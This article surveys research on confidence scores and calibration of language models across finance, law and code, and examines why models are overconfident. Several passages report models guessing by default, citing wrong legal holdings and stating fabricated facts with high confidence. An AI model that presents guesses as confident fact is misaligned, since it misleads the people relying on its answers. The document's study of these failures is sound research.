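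The results for individual names are more modest. Only 40.5% of the names the model extracted from filings were correct. Keeping the 60% with the highest span probability raised that to 56.4%. A BERT tagger, an older kind of model that labels the words of a sentence instead of writing a list, did far better. Two thirds of its names were correct, and among the half it was most confident about, 98.7% were correct.

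A bank that tested only on filings would therefore choose BERT and trust its scores, which had an AUROC of 0.922 on filings. The AUROC dropped to 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. Such a drop is a typical risk of domain shift, where the data a model is used on differs from the data used to fit it.

On financial news, withholding doubtful sentences still cut the Qwen model's error rate from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%, but only if the bank accepted just a small share of the sentences. On tweets, none of the scores could be used to select a safe subset of useful size. About 95% of the model's lists contained an error, so even with a perfect score the bank could have safely accepted only about 15 of the 300 tweets. This failure is mostly due to the extraction model and is little evidence about the quality of the scores. Zheng and colleagues recommend a separate check for unfamiliar kinds of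 text before applying any threshold, though they did not build one.

Between 4% and 8% of the extracted names did not appear in the sentence. The third of names with the lowest span probability contained 67% of these invented names on tweets, 61% on filings and 39% on news. It would have contained about 33% if span probability were unrelated to invention. Span probability therefore helps somewhat in detecting invented names, although a program could find all of them by searching the sentence.

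### Choosing a legal precedent

Early evidence from law was discouraging. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024) describes a study in which GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 each answered more than 200,000 questions about US court cases. They hallucinated in 69% to 88% of their answers and were all overconfident, especially on complex questions and cases from lower courts. When the researchers later added GPT-4, it hallucinated least, but its confidence matched its accuracy less well than GPT-3.5's did (ECE of 0.190 against 0.099). These models are long out of date, and they had to answer entirely from memory.

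Newer evidence concerns a subtler mistake, citing a real case for something it does not support. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) refers to a public database that by October 2026 listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. Of these, 933 involved this mistake.

Demir's study uses the 5,314 test questions from CaseHOLD, a much larger set of multiple-choice questions made from US court opinions. When judges cite an earlier case, they often add in brackets its holding, the legal point that the earlier court decided. Each question shows a passage with the holding removed and asks which of five holdings belongs there. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five is correct. To make this the right answer in 1,670 randomly chosen questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case.

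One passage, for example, says that a court should not introduce a remedy just because it looks fairer in hindsight. When the correct holding was removed from the options, all six of the study's generative models (ordinary language models that write their answers) chose a holding about remedies sought too late. Three of the four decision models, which return only probabilities (as Jev did in the rheumatology study), correctly chose "none". The table shows the results for seven of the ten models.

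| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when a holding was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |

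Jev made the fewest wrong choices, but it rejected about a quarter of the questions that had a correct holding. No model was good at both avoiding wrong choices and accepting questions that had a correct holding. The decision models have the advantage that a law firm can set its own threshold on the probability of "none". That probability distinguished questions that had a correct holding from those that didn't, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.89.

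The generative models in the main study returned only an option, so the data on their confidence comes from a pilot on 1,000 questions in which GPT-6 Luna also had to state its confidence. When no listed holding was correct, Luna still chose a holding in 60% of cases, with an average stated confidence of 0.91 in those wrong choices. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for the two decision models that answered the same questions.

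A threshold was more useful than these figures suggest. When Demir treated every answer with a stated confidence below 0.90 as an abstention, Luna's wrong choices fell to about the same level as with a second check by a decision model. Luna's confidence must have carried some information about which answers were wrong, even though its values were far too high. But this threshold was nearly equal to the average confidence of the wrong answers, so a lawyer who chose 0.80 as a cautious threshold would probably have accepted most of them. Demir notes that finding a threshold that works takes labelled data. The pilot also doesn't report how many correct answers were lost at 0.90, so a firm can't judge whether the threshold is worth using.

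Checking one model against another needs no threshold. Demir tested this on 3,720 questions, accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions, while model costs rose by about 1%. The share of questions sent to a lawyer even though the correct holding was listed rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The lawyer's total workload would be higher, because Demir counts a question sent for review as a correct result if no listed holding was right. Even so, halving the wrong citations seems worthwhile when each one could end up in a court filing. About 350 would remain, all cases where both models chose the same wrong holding.

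### Programs and database queries

Code looks like the easiest domain in which to test a confidence score, because researchers can run a program to see whether it works. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested scores this way on code that five models from OpenAI and Google wrote for 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, the database query language. A Python or Java program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, and an SQL query if its output matched that of a reference query.

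The table gives each score's AUROC, averaged over the five models. Lowest token certainty is measured like first-token confidence, but at the position where the model was least certain.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Lowest token certainty | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
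| Asking whether the program is correct | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Functional entropy (ten extra programs) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Some individual results are much weaker than the averages. Sequence probability barely separated working SQL queries from broken ones when the queries were written by Gemini 2.5 Pro (AUROC 0.529) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.554), the two most accurate models on those problems.

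Gemini 2.5 Pro's results also show that a good calibration result can be misleading. On Python, its sequence probability had an ECE of only 0.015, but its AUROC was just 0.580, so it was poor at separating correct code from incorrect code. The ECE was low because the scores averaged about 0.9, which happened to be close to the 91% of problems the model solved. On SQL, the model solved 45%, but its scores seem to have averaged about 0.97, and the ECE rose to 0.521. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL's restricted grammar makes each next token easy to predict whether or not the query is right.

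Standard semantic entropy, which compares several answers, failed on code. The small model it uses to check whether two texts mean the same thing was trained on ordinary language, and it put nearly all the programs for a problem into one group. With one exception, semantic entropy's AUROC on Python was between 0.50 and 0.53. Functional entropy uses the same formula but replaces the small model with a large language model, which is used to assess whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. Functional entropy or a close variant had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and programming language. Using five extra programs worked almost as well as using ten.

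This improvement requires several more model calls per problem, plus the calls to the judge. A developer who can generate only one program per problem can use a token-based score instead. Of these, the lowest token certainty performed best in 12 of 15 combinations. The study does not include the newest models, and two of its five models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024.

Results are worse for small open models. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested 17 confidence scores on Python programs from four coding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On two sets of short problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, no score reached an AUROC of 0.70 for any model, and the best-performing score differed between models.

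In one example, CodeLlama wrote two programs that had to compare the numbers in a list with one another. One compared every pair and passed, while the other compared only neighbouring numbers and failed, yet their average token probabilities were similar. The mistake was in the choice of method, and after that choice the rest of the code was easy to predict.

On BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks that use many software libraries, filtering by confidence lowered the success rate of two of the models. CodeLlama solved 6.5% of all the tasks and QwenCoder 8.2%, but the tenth of programs that each model was most confident in included none that worked. Chance can't explain this, since a random tenth would have contained about seven working programs from CodeLlama and nine from QwenCoder.

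The cause may, however, be a recurring fault in QwenCoder's output, such as repeated text or answers in the wrong format, rather than general overconfidence. QwenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder both solved 66% of the problems in MBPP+, but QwenCoder solved only 8.2% of BigCodeBench tasks, against 20.6% for DeepSeek-Coder. Some of QwenCoder's failed BigCodeBench programs also had unusually high confidence in every token. Such a fault would produce both patterns, because repetitive text is very easy to predict. Rathnasuriya and Yang do not examine this possibility. For DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder, keeping only the most confident programs modestly raised accuracy on BigCodeBench.

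As in the financial study, scores based on a few tokens often do better than an average over the whole output. *Functional Entropy* found a higher AUROC for minimum token probability than for sequence probability in 11 of 15 combinations. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports the same for models that edit existing code. For most models, the sequence-level scores of right and wrong edits were only 0.01 to 0.03 apart, compared with 0.13 to 0.26 for the minimum. Part of this difference arises because averages over long outputs cluster near 1. But the minimum also had the strongest rank correlation with correctness, and rank correlation does not depend on scale.

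### What counts as a correct answer

The financial study counts a name as correct only if its wording and type both match an annotator's label. Extracting "Apple" where the annotator marked "Apple Inc." is an error, though it would matter little to most banks. High confidence in such a near miss lowers the AUROC, which may therefore understate how well span probability detects serious errors. Different teams also annotated the filings, the news and the tweets, so some of the apparent loss of reliability may come from differences in how they annotated, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

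Their AUROC covers only the names the model extracted, so it leaves out the names the model missed. On news, the model missed about 82% of the names in the text. A missed name has no tokens, so it has no span probability, just as the missing blood clot had none in the radiology answers. For a sanctions check, missed names are probably more dangerous than wrongly extracted ones.

In Demir's legal test, the correct answer is the holding that the citing court wrote, so there is little room for dispute. This makes the measurements cleaner than in finance, but the question is narrower than the one a lawyer faces. A case can have the right holding and still be useless because a later court overruled it or it comes from the wrong jurisdiction. The test includes no such cases, so a score that did well on it might still be high for an overruled case.

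Demir also chose how often the correct holding was missing. It was absent from 31% of the questions, and Gemini's rate of wrong citations was 18.4%. If it had been absent from only 5%, and Gemini had behaved the same way on questions with and without the correct holding, the rate would have been about 11%. How often a real legal search misses the right case is unknown, and a firm would need to measure this before using either percentage.

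Code can be checked by running it, without a human judge, but the resulting labels are only as reliable as the tests. Some of the Java labels may be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the Python problems, many of them from programming competitions, but only 53% of the Java ones, which are translations of basic exercises. Java itself is unlikely to be that difficult for the model. Some of the translated problems may leave out details that their tests check, so reasonable programs would be labelled as wrong. Such errors could partly explain why every confidence score performed poorly on Java. Bouchard and colleagues instead attribute the poor performance to Java's rigid boilerplate, which makes the sampled programs more alike.

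Tests can also be too lenient. A program that passes them may fail on an untested input, and a wrong query can return the right rows from one particular database. Working code can also be insecure. A login query, for example, may let every legitimate user in and also let an attacker read the whole database. If a researcher runs only functional tests, a confidence of 0.95 in that query counts as evidence that the score is reliable. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) therefore asks models for two confidence scores, one for whether the program works and one for whether it is secure, and runs a different set of tests for each.

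## Why are models confident when they are wrong?

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage its probabilities are often well calibrated. Much of the overconfidence seems to come later, from the training that turns the model into an assistant and from the way people question it. Some causes raise nearly all scores together, which harms calibration but leaves the ranking of answers largely intact. Others raise the scores of wrong answers in particular, and this damage is much harder to repair.

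### One fact in many wordings

Some misleading scores are too low rather than too high. In the earlier example, a model put 0.95 on three correct ways of saying "twice a day", but only 0.45 on the word it actually wrote. If a function $B$ sorts every possible answer $z$ to a question $x$ by meaning, the probability of a meaning $k$ is

$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

A token-based score uses the probability of one wording of a statement instead of the sum over all its wordings, so it can mark a true statement as doubtful. This harms calibration. It also harms ranking when some facts can be worded in more ways than others. For example, a diagnosis code has one correct form, while a dosing instruction may have a dozen.

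In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence score. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated on trivia and mathematics if they answered directly. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters.

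Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should remove miscalibration because correcting it reduces the model's training loss. Suppose a model gives its most likely meaning 70% on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Moving some probability away from that meaning would reduce the loss. This argument holds only if the model can estimate from the question alone how likely each meaning is, before it produces the first word. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvements remain. They assume that training finds the easy improvements, and their experiments support this.

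Even a calibrated model is wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives with 0.95 confidence. But the gaps between confidence and accuracy in medicine, law and code are far too large for this to explain them.

### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of marking tests encourages models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, which is never worse than declining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. A guess then earns

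$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive only if $p > t$. At $t = 0.9$, an error costs nine points.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 100 questions about popular misconceptions, each with an empty space where a supporting document should have been. Without any instruction about declining, all three answered every question. When the prompt asked them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100 and GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 62. So at least the two stronger models were able to decline, but they answered by default. Hintsanen counts every answer as a hallucination, which is harsh because some were probably correct from memory.

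A model that guesses gives more wrong answers, but not necessarily with higher confidence scores. The model that gave three different birthdays was guessing, and a self-consistency check would have detected this. Guessing mainly harms people who see only the text, because a guess looks the same as a well-known fact.

### Fine-tuning for a specialised task

Organisations often adapt a general model by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example outputs token by token. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own discharge letters. The model learns to assign the letters' standard phrases probabilities close to 1, so the sequence probability of a new letter rises even if the model is no better at getting the doses right.

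*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports a test of this with six models on three tasks: translation, questions about supplied passages, and mathematics. In one example, a model first answered correctly that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70. For 51% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about passages, the average log-probability rose between the first and last rounds of training while the quality of the answer fell. The opposite happened for 12%. By contrast, 80% of Flan-T5's translations improved while their scores fell.

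The study's main result concerns ranking, although the paper calls it calibration. Across 216 combinations of model, task and score, fine-tuning made the ranking worse in 112 and better in 104. The nearly even split may be partly an artefact. Entropy is high when a model is uncertain, so it has to be reversed before it can serve as a confidence score, and the figures suggest that this wasn't done. In a separate test before fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.687 for average token probability and 0.317 for average entropy. These add up to almost exactly 1, as expected if the two scores rank answers in opposite orders. Fine-tuning that improved the ranking by probability would then be counted as making the ranking by entropy worse, which would push the totals towards an even split.

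The results for average log-probability alone avoid this problem, and this score ranks answers in the same order as sequence probability. In these results, fine-tuning improved the ranking in 13 of 18 model-task combinations, and four of the five declines were in mathematics. Some of the improvement may reflect a poor starting point, because several of the models were hardly attempting the task before fine-tuning. The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect fine-tuning to ruin the ranking, but choosing a new threshold afterwards is well justified.

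### Preference and reinforcement training

Most assistants also go through training that rewards good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model grades them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Both can concentrate probability on a few answers, an effect called sharpening.

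A small calculation shows why rewards have this effect. Suppose a model sees many similar referral letters with an illegible dose, and the right dose is 50 mg in 60% of them and 25 mg in the rest. Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to 50 mg. In supervised training, the average loss is

$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.6$, the calibrated value. If the model instead earns one point for each correct dose, its average reward is

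$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The best strategy is always to write 50 mg, and a model that did so would have a confidence of 1 and be wrong 40% of the time. Real training methods limit how far the model can move from its starting point, so the probabilities usually stop short of 1. If they keep their order, sharpening harms calibration but not ranking.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after the training that made them assistants. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.158. For Qwen3 4B, it rose from 0.04 to 0.24, even though accuracy improved from 68% to 73%. This training usually combines supervised and reward-based stages, so the comparison doesn't show which stage raised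 the error. Nakkiran and colleagues provide some evidence from three versions of Mistral 7B. The version with only supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated than the one that also had preference training, which was clearly miscalibrated.

If rewards cause sharpening, more supervised training might undo it. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested this in *Know When You're Wrong*, using a version of Qwen3 4B already trained with reinforcement learning. They trained it further in three ways on the same data from seven question sets. For multiple-choice questions, the confidence score was the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of all the options. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

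| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Preference training | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised training improved both ranking and calibration. Xie and colleagues write in the abstract that the other two methods made confidence less reliable, but their results hardly support this. Both methods lowered ECE, and only preference training lowered AUROC, by 0.021. They attribute the lower ECE to the gain in accuracy. Because the model had already been through reinforcement learning, the experiment is much better evidence that supervised training makes confidence more reliable than that reinforcement learning made it less reliable in the first place.

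The repair may also work less well elsewhere. The supervised version was trained on the same seven kinds of question as in the test, and also on judging whether answers were correct. This probably explains why the result looks so much better than those in *Confident in a Confidence Score*, where the models were trained only to write outputs. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters is also training it only to write outputs.

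Sharpening also makes a threshold hard to adjust. Xie and colleagues built a system that searched for documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a search from 25% to only 31%, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. After supervised training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. A hospital with a sharpened model would have little control over how many doses its pharmacist checks, even if the scores ranked the doses reasonably well.

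### Answers under the model's own name

Chat software labels each passage of a conversation as coming from the user or the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this label affects confidence. They showed each model an MMLU question with one of the four options as its answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Depending on how they asked, models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the same answer when it was in the assistant's turn. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

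One simple remedy that has been suggested is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score. This reduced ECE by between 0.10 and 0.26 on average for the six open models. But the test may exaggerate the benefit. The models rated all four options for every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong by design, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved ECE. If a hospital's model is right about 90% of the time, the same change could make its scores too low.

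The difference also appeared on arithmetic problems and on MMLU questions without listed options, so it is not limited to multiple choice. The study does not report AUROC, so it is unknown whether the remedy helps to find errors. If the remedy lowers the scores of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, the ranking will stay the same.

### Hard questions

Overconfidence tends to grow as questions become harder, because confidence falls more slowly than accuracy. Psychologists have long observed this in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues measured it in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), using a test whose difficulty could be set exactly. They gave 11 models a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess the age of death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life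 tables give the true probability, so no judge had to label the answers.

The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. When the guess had to be within one year, their average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues defined the difficulty of a question as 1 minus the best possible guess's probability of being correct. If a model guesses about as well as possible but always states the same confidence, its overconfidence rises by one point for every point of difficulty, a slope of 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its stated confidence, which averaged 80%, hardly changed with difficulty. The average slope was 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models,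 which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

Confidence that falls too slowly as questions get harder mainly harms calibration. As long as it falls somewhat, it can still rank correct answers above wrong ones. This ranking is more at risk when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, as on the specialist medical questions where scores were near chance. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found a milder case with 201 questions about local news from the Marathi-speaking part of India. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stated its confidence after answering, had an ECE of 0.255, compared with 0.077 on English trivia, and an AUROC of 0.616, compared with 0.703.

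The language itself seems to matter less. When Kale translated the English trivia questions into Marathi, Claude's ECE rose by only 0.045. The local questions differed from the trivia in other ways too, so missing knowledge is not the only possible explanation, but it is plausible enough that it should worry anyone who uses a model on rare diseases or obscure regulations.

### Reasoning before the answer

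Reasoning gives a model more to base its confidence on, but a fluent argument for a wrong answer can make that answer seem more likely. Before GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted a problem, Kale asked them how likely they were to solve it. The models then wrote out their reasoning and an answer, and rated the answer in response to a further request.

| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
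|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Three of the four combinations improved, but Claude's confidence on logic puzzles became less reliable. A change in accuracy cannot explain this, because both ratings concern the same answers. The harm to calibration is clearer than the harm to ranking, because the rise in ECE is well outside the margin of error and the fall in AUROC is not.

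Kale's limit of 450 tokens per output may have contributed to this, because that is short for a puzzle that takes many steps. If the limit cut off a sound argument before its conclusion, the test would presumably count the answer as wrong, while Claude might still rate it highly based on the argument so far.

Michael and colleagues' results are more favourable to reasoning. On the life-expectancy questions, the reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. But the chat models were also prompted to reason step by step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The reasoning models were also generally stronger, and a model that has memorised enough of a life table can calculate the right confidence.

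Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning can even make confidence too low. When base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always correct, but its share was well below 100% because many other attempts were wrong. Assistants were also underconfident on these problems but overconfident on harder, competition-style ones. These results fit the researchers' theory, because a model that needs a page of working to reach an answer can hardly estimate its distribution of answers in advance.

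Token probabilities have a more basic problem, already noted for examination answers. Once the reasoning has named an option, its letter is almost certain to follow, so a span probability measured on the final answer mostly reflects whether the answer matches the reasoning. This harms ranking as well as calibration. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but concluded that the reasoning had biased the token probabilities.

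### Conflicting documents

If a patient's referral letter gives a dose of 50 mg and the medication list gives 100 mg, a careful reader would notice the conflict and ask about it. A model may instead pick one of the doses, and its answer may show few signs of uncertainty because that dose appears in a document.

Hintsanen tested this with a program that withholds answers with too little support, called a gate. It uses no token probabilities. For each question, it combines three numbers between 0 and 1: the agreement $A$ among three sampled answers, the similarity $P$ between answers to differently worded versions of the question, and the share $C$ of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The lack of support is

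$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3},$$

and the gate withholds any answer with $S$ above 0.55.

When sources conflicted, the gate let through a one-sided answer to seven of ten questions for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Hintsanen reports that these answers had an agreement of at least 0.67, a similarity of at least 0.46 and a word share of at least 0.26. Even an answer with the lowest value on all three would have an $S$ of 0.54 and pass. The gate missed these answers because it measured stability, and the models were stable in their choice. A token-based score would probably not do much better, since a dose copied from the input is easy to predict.

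A plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient worked far better. With it, both models declined all ten conflicting questions, though they also declined one of the ten questions they should have answered. Hintsanen recommends combining the instruction with the gate, which takes about 22 model calls per question. But for these two models, the combination was right on 98% of the study's 50 questions, the same as the instruction alone. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the combination was right on 96% and the instruction alone on 94%, a difference of one question.

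The gate withheld 98 to 100 of the 100 answers in the test with empty documents, but this is weak evidence that it can recognise errors. Without a document, $C$ is always 0, so an answer can pass only if $A$ and $P$ add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. The gate would have withheld many correct answers for the same reason. There were only ten conflicting questions, and all three models are old, so the 70% failure rate is best read as an illustration of the problem.

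### Errors made with confidence

Kale also had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers by cause. Answers with fabricated facts had the highest average confidence, 0.84 before the attempt and 0.76 after it. This ranking is partly circular, because the annotators' definition of fabrication required the model to state the false fact confidently, and answers that hedged went into another category. The drop suggests that asking the model to look again at a fabricated answer lowers its confidence only slightly.

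A better formula can help when there is some doubt to find. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, propose a score that is less easily diluted than sequence probability and less sensitive to a single odd token than the minimum. A program first averages the token probabilities within each word to get a word confidence $q_k$. It then averages each pair of neighbouring words and keeps the lowest pair:

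$$C_{\text{LSC}} = \min_k \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}.$$

Suppose a model writes "takes 50 mg daily" with word confidences of 0.99, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.99. The three pairs of adjacent words average 0.695, 0.65 and 0.945. The score is the lowest average, 0.65, which also marks "50 mg" as the doubtful part. A rare but correct name with a probability of 0.10 would lower the minimum token probability to 0.10, but the new score would be about 0.55 if the name's neighbours were near 1.

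Qiao and colleagues tested the score on four sets of questions with four older models. Its average AUROC was 15 to 18 percentage points above that of perplexity and about 4 to 5 points above that of the minimum token probability. Some of the gain may come from answer length. They labelled answers by their similarity to short reference answers, which tends to mark long answers as wrong. Long answers also contain more pairs, so their lowest pair tends to score lower. But their perplexity often improves, because most of their words are predictable. This could explain why perplexity did worse than chance on some sets. For Llama 2 on SQuAD, its AUROC was 0.39, compared with 0.84 for the new score.

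The new score was much less reliable on responses in which people had labelled the hallucinations. Its AUROC was 0.587 on 899 RAGTruth responses, which models had written from supplied material, compared with an average of about 0.79 on the four question sets. Perplexity scored 0.473 and the minimum token probability 0.428. Measuring confidence in the right place evidently helps, but 0.587 is still not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

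Suppose the referral letter says 25 mg and the model writes "takes 50 mg daily" with a confidence of 0.99 in every word. The lowest pair, the sequence probability, the span probability and the minimum are all 0.99. Repeated sampling could also miss the error, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge. With these probabilities, there is about a 90% chance that ten further samples would all repeat the wrong dose.

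This puts a ceiling on every score that uses only the model's own doubt. Suppose a share $h$ of the wrong answers have token probabilities that look just like those of correct answers. A score based on these probabilities can do no better than chance on that share. Even if it ranks every other wrong answer below every correct one,

$$\text{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2}h + (1-h) = 1 - \frac{h}{2}.$$

If 40% of the errors are of this kind, no formula can score above 0.80, however it combines the probabilities. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the same share of correct answers as of these errors. In the example, the sign of the error is the "25 mg" in the referral letter, and a program can find it only by comparing the answer with the letter.

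## Can labelled data correct a poor score?

Labelled answers show how often a model is right at each value of its score, which can't be calculated from token probabilities alone. A hospital that has checked 1,000 extracted doses can use the labels to rescale the score, to train a better predictor of errors, or to choose a threshold that keeps errors below a limit. Rescaling is easy and usually fixes calibration, but catching more errors is harder because it takes information that the original score doesn't contain.

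### Rescaling the score

Temperature scaling flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. If the options have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the rescaled probability of option $k$ is

$$\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_{j} p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence in the leading option, and a temperature below 1 raises it. With two options and $T = 2$, the formula takes the square root of the odds. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, which become about 10 to 1, or 0.91. A probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, which become about 4.4 to 1, or 0.81. To choose $T$, a program tries different values on labelled answers held out from the model's training and keeps the value that makes the labels most probable.

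With two options, no temperature can move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. The hospital's shifted score, for example, gave 0.65 to answers that were 95% correct and 0.40 to answers that were 70% correct, and temperature scaling could never raise 0.40 to 0.70. Platt scaling can, because it fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$s' = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-a\log\frac{s}{1-s} - b\big)}.$$

With $a = 2.05$ and $b = 1.68$, a score of 0.65 becomes 0.95 and a score of 0.40 becomes 0.70, which reduces the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.30 to 0.

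Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. It sorts the labelled answers by score and merges neighbours wherever accuracy falls as the score rises. Suppose five answers with scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third are out of order, so they both get their average, 0.5, and the corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method can fit almost any rising curve when it has hundreds of labels, but with only these five it would give every later answer that scores 0.90 or more a confidence of 1, based on two labels.

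None of this helps much with finding errors. If $g$ is a strictly increasing function, then for any correct answer with score $s^+$ and any wrong answer with score $s^-$,

$$g(s^+) > g(s^-) \iff s^+ > s^-.$$

AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so it stays the same, as does the risk-coverage curve. A hospital that used to send its pharmacist the doses scoring below 0.50 would now send those scoring below 0.80, which would be the same 200 doses. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) fitted a temperature of 1.69 to a detector that sorts responses into faithful and hallucinated. The detector's AUROC was 0.977 before and after.

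There are two small exceptions. Isotonic regression creates ties, which can change AUROC slightly. Temperature scaling can reorder answers when there are more than two options, because the new score depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other options. In the earlier example, "50" had a probability of 0.40 and either two strong rivals or sixty weak ones. A temperature of 2 lowers that probability to 0.37 with two rivals and 0.10 with sixty. Neither effect can make a score useful if it contains no information, and the margin remained at chance on specialist medical questions after attempts to correct it.

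### Token probabilities in mathematics

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested these corrections on five open models and three sets of school mathematics problems. The models wrote out their working and then a final number. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and problem set, sequence probability over the whole response had a lower ECE than the span probability of the final number. One would expect this if the number is easy to predict once the working is written.

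The probabilities of the final number were badly overconfident, but a few labels were enough to correct them. Llama 3.1 8B solved only 35% of the problems in GSMHard, the hardest set, and the average token probability of its final answers had an ECE of 0.62. Isotonic regression reduced this to 0.06 and temperature scaling to 0.09. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE of this score in all 15 combinations, but it could worsen other scores that were already good. When Llama 3.2 3B judged whether its own answers to GSM8K, an easier set, were true, isotonic regression raised the ECE from 0.055 to 0.076.

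However, corrected scores can have a low ECE without helping to identify errors. Qwen3 4B solved 93.8% of the GSM8K problems, and its uncorrected ECE was 0.062, exactly the gap between its accuracy and 1. Practically all its final answers must therefore have scored close to 1. A correction could remove this gap by scoring every answer 0.94, which would not identify any errors. Ma and colleagues measured calibration error and Brier scores but not AUROC, so it is unclear how many errors the corrected scores would catch.

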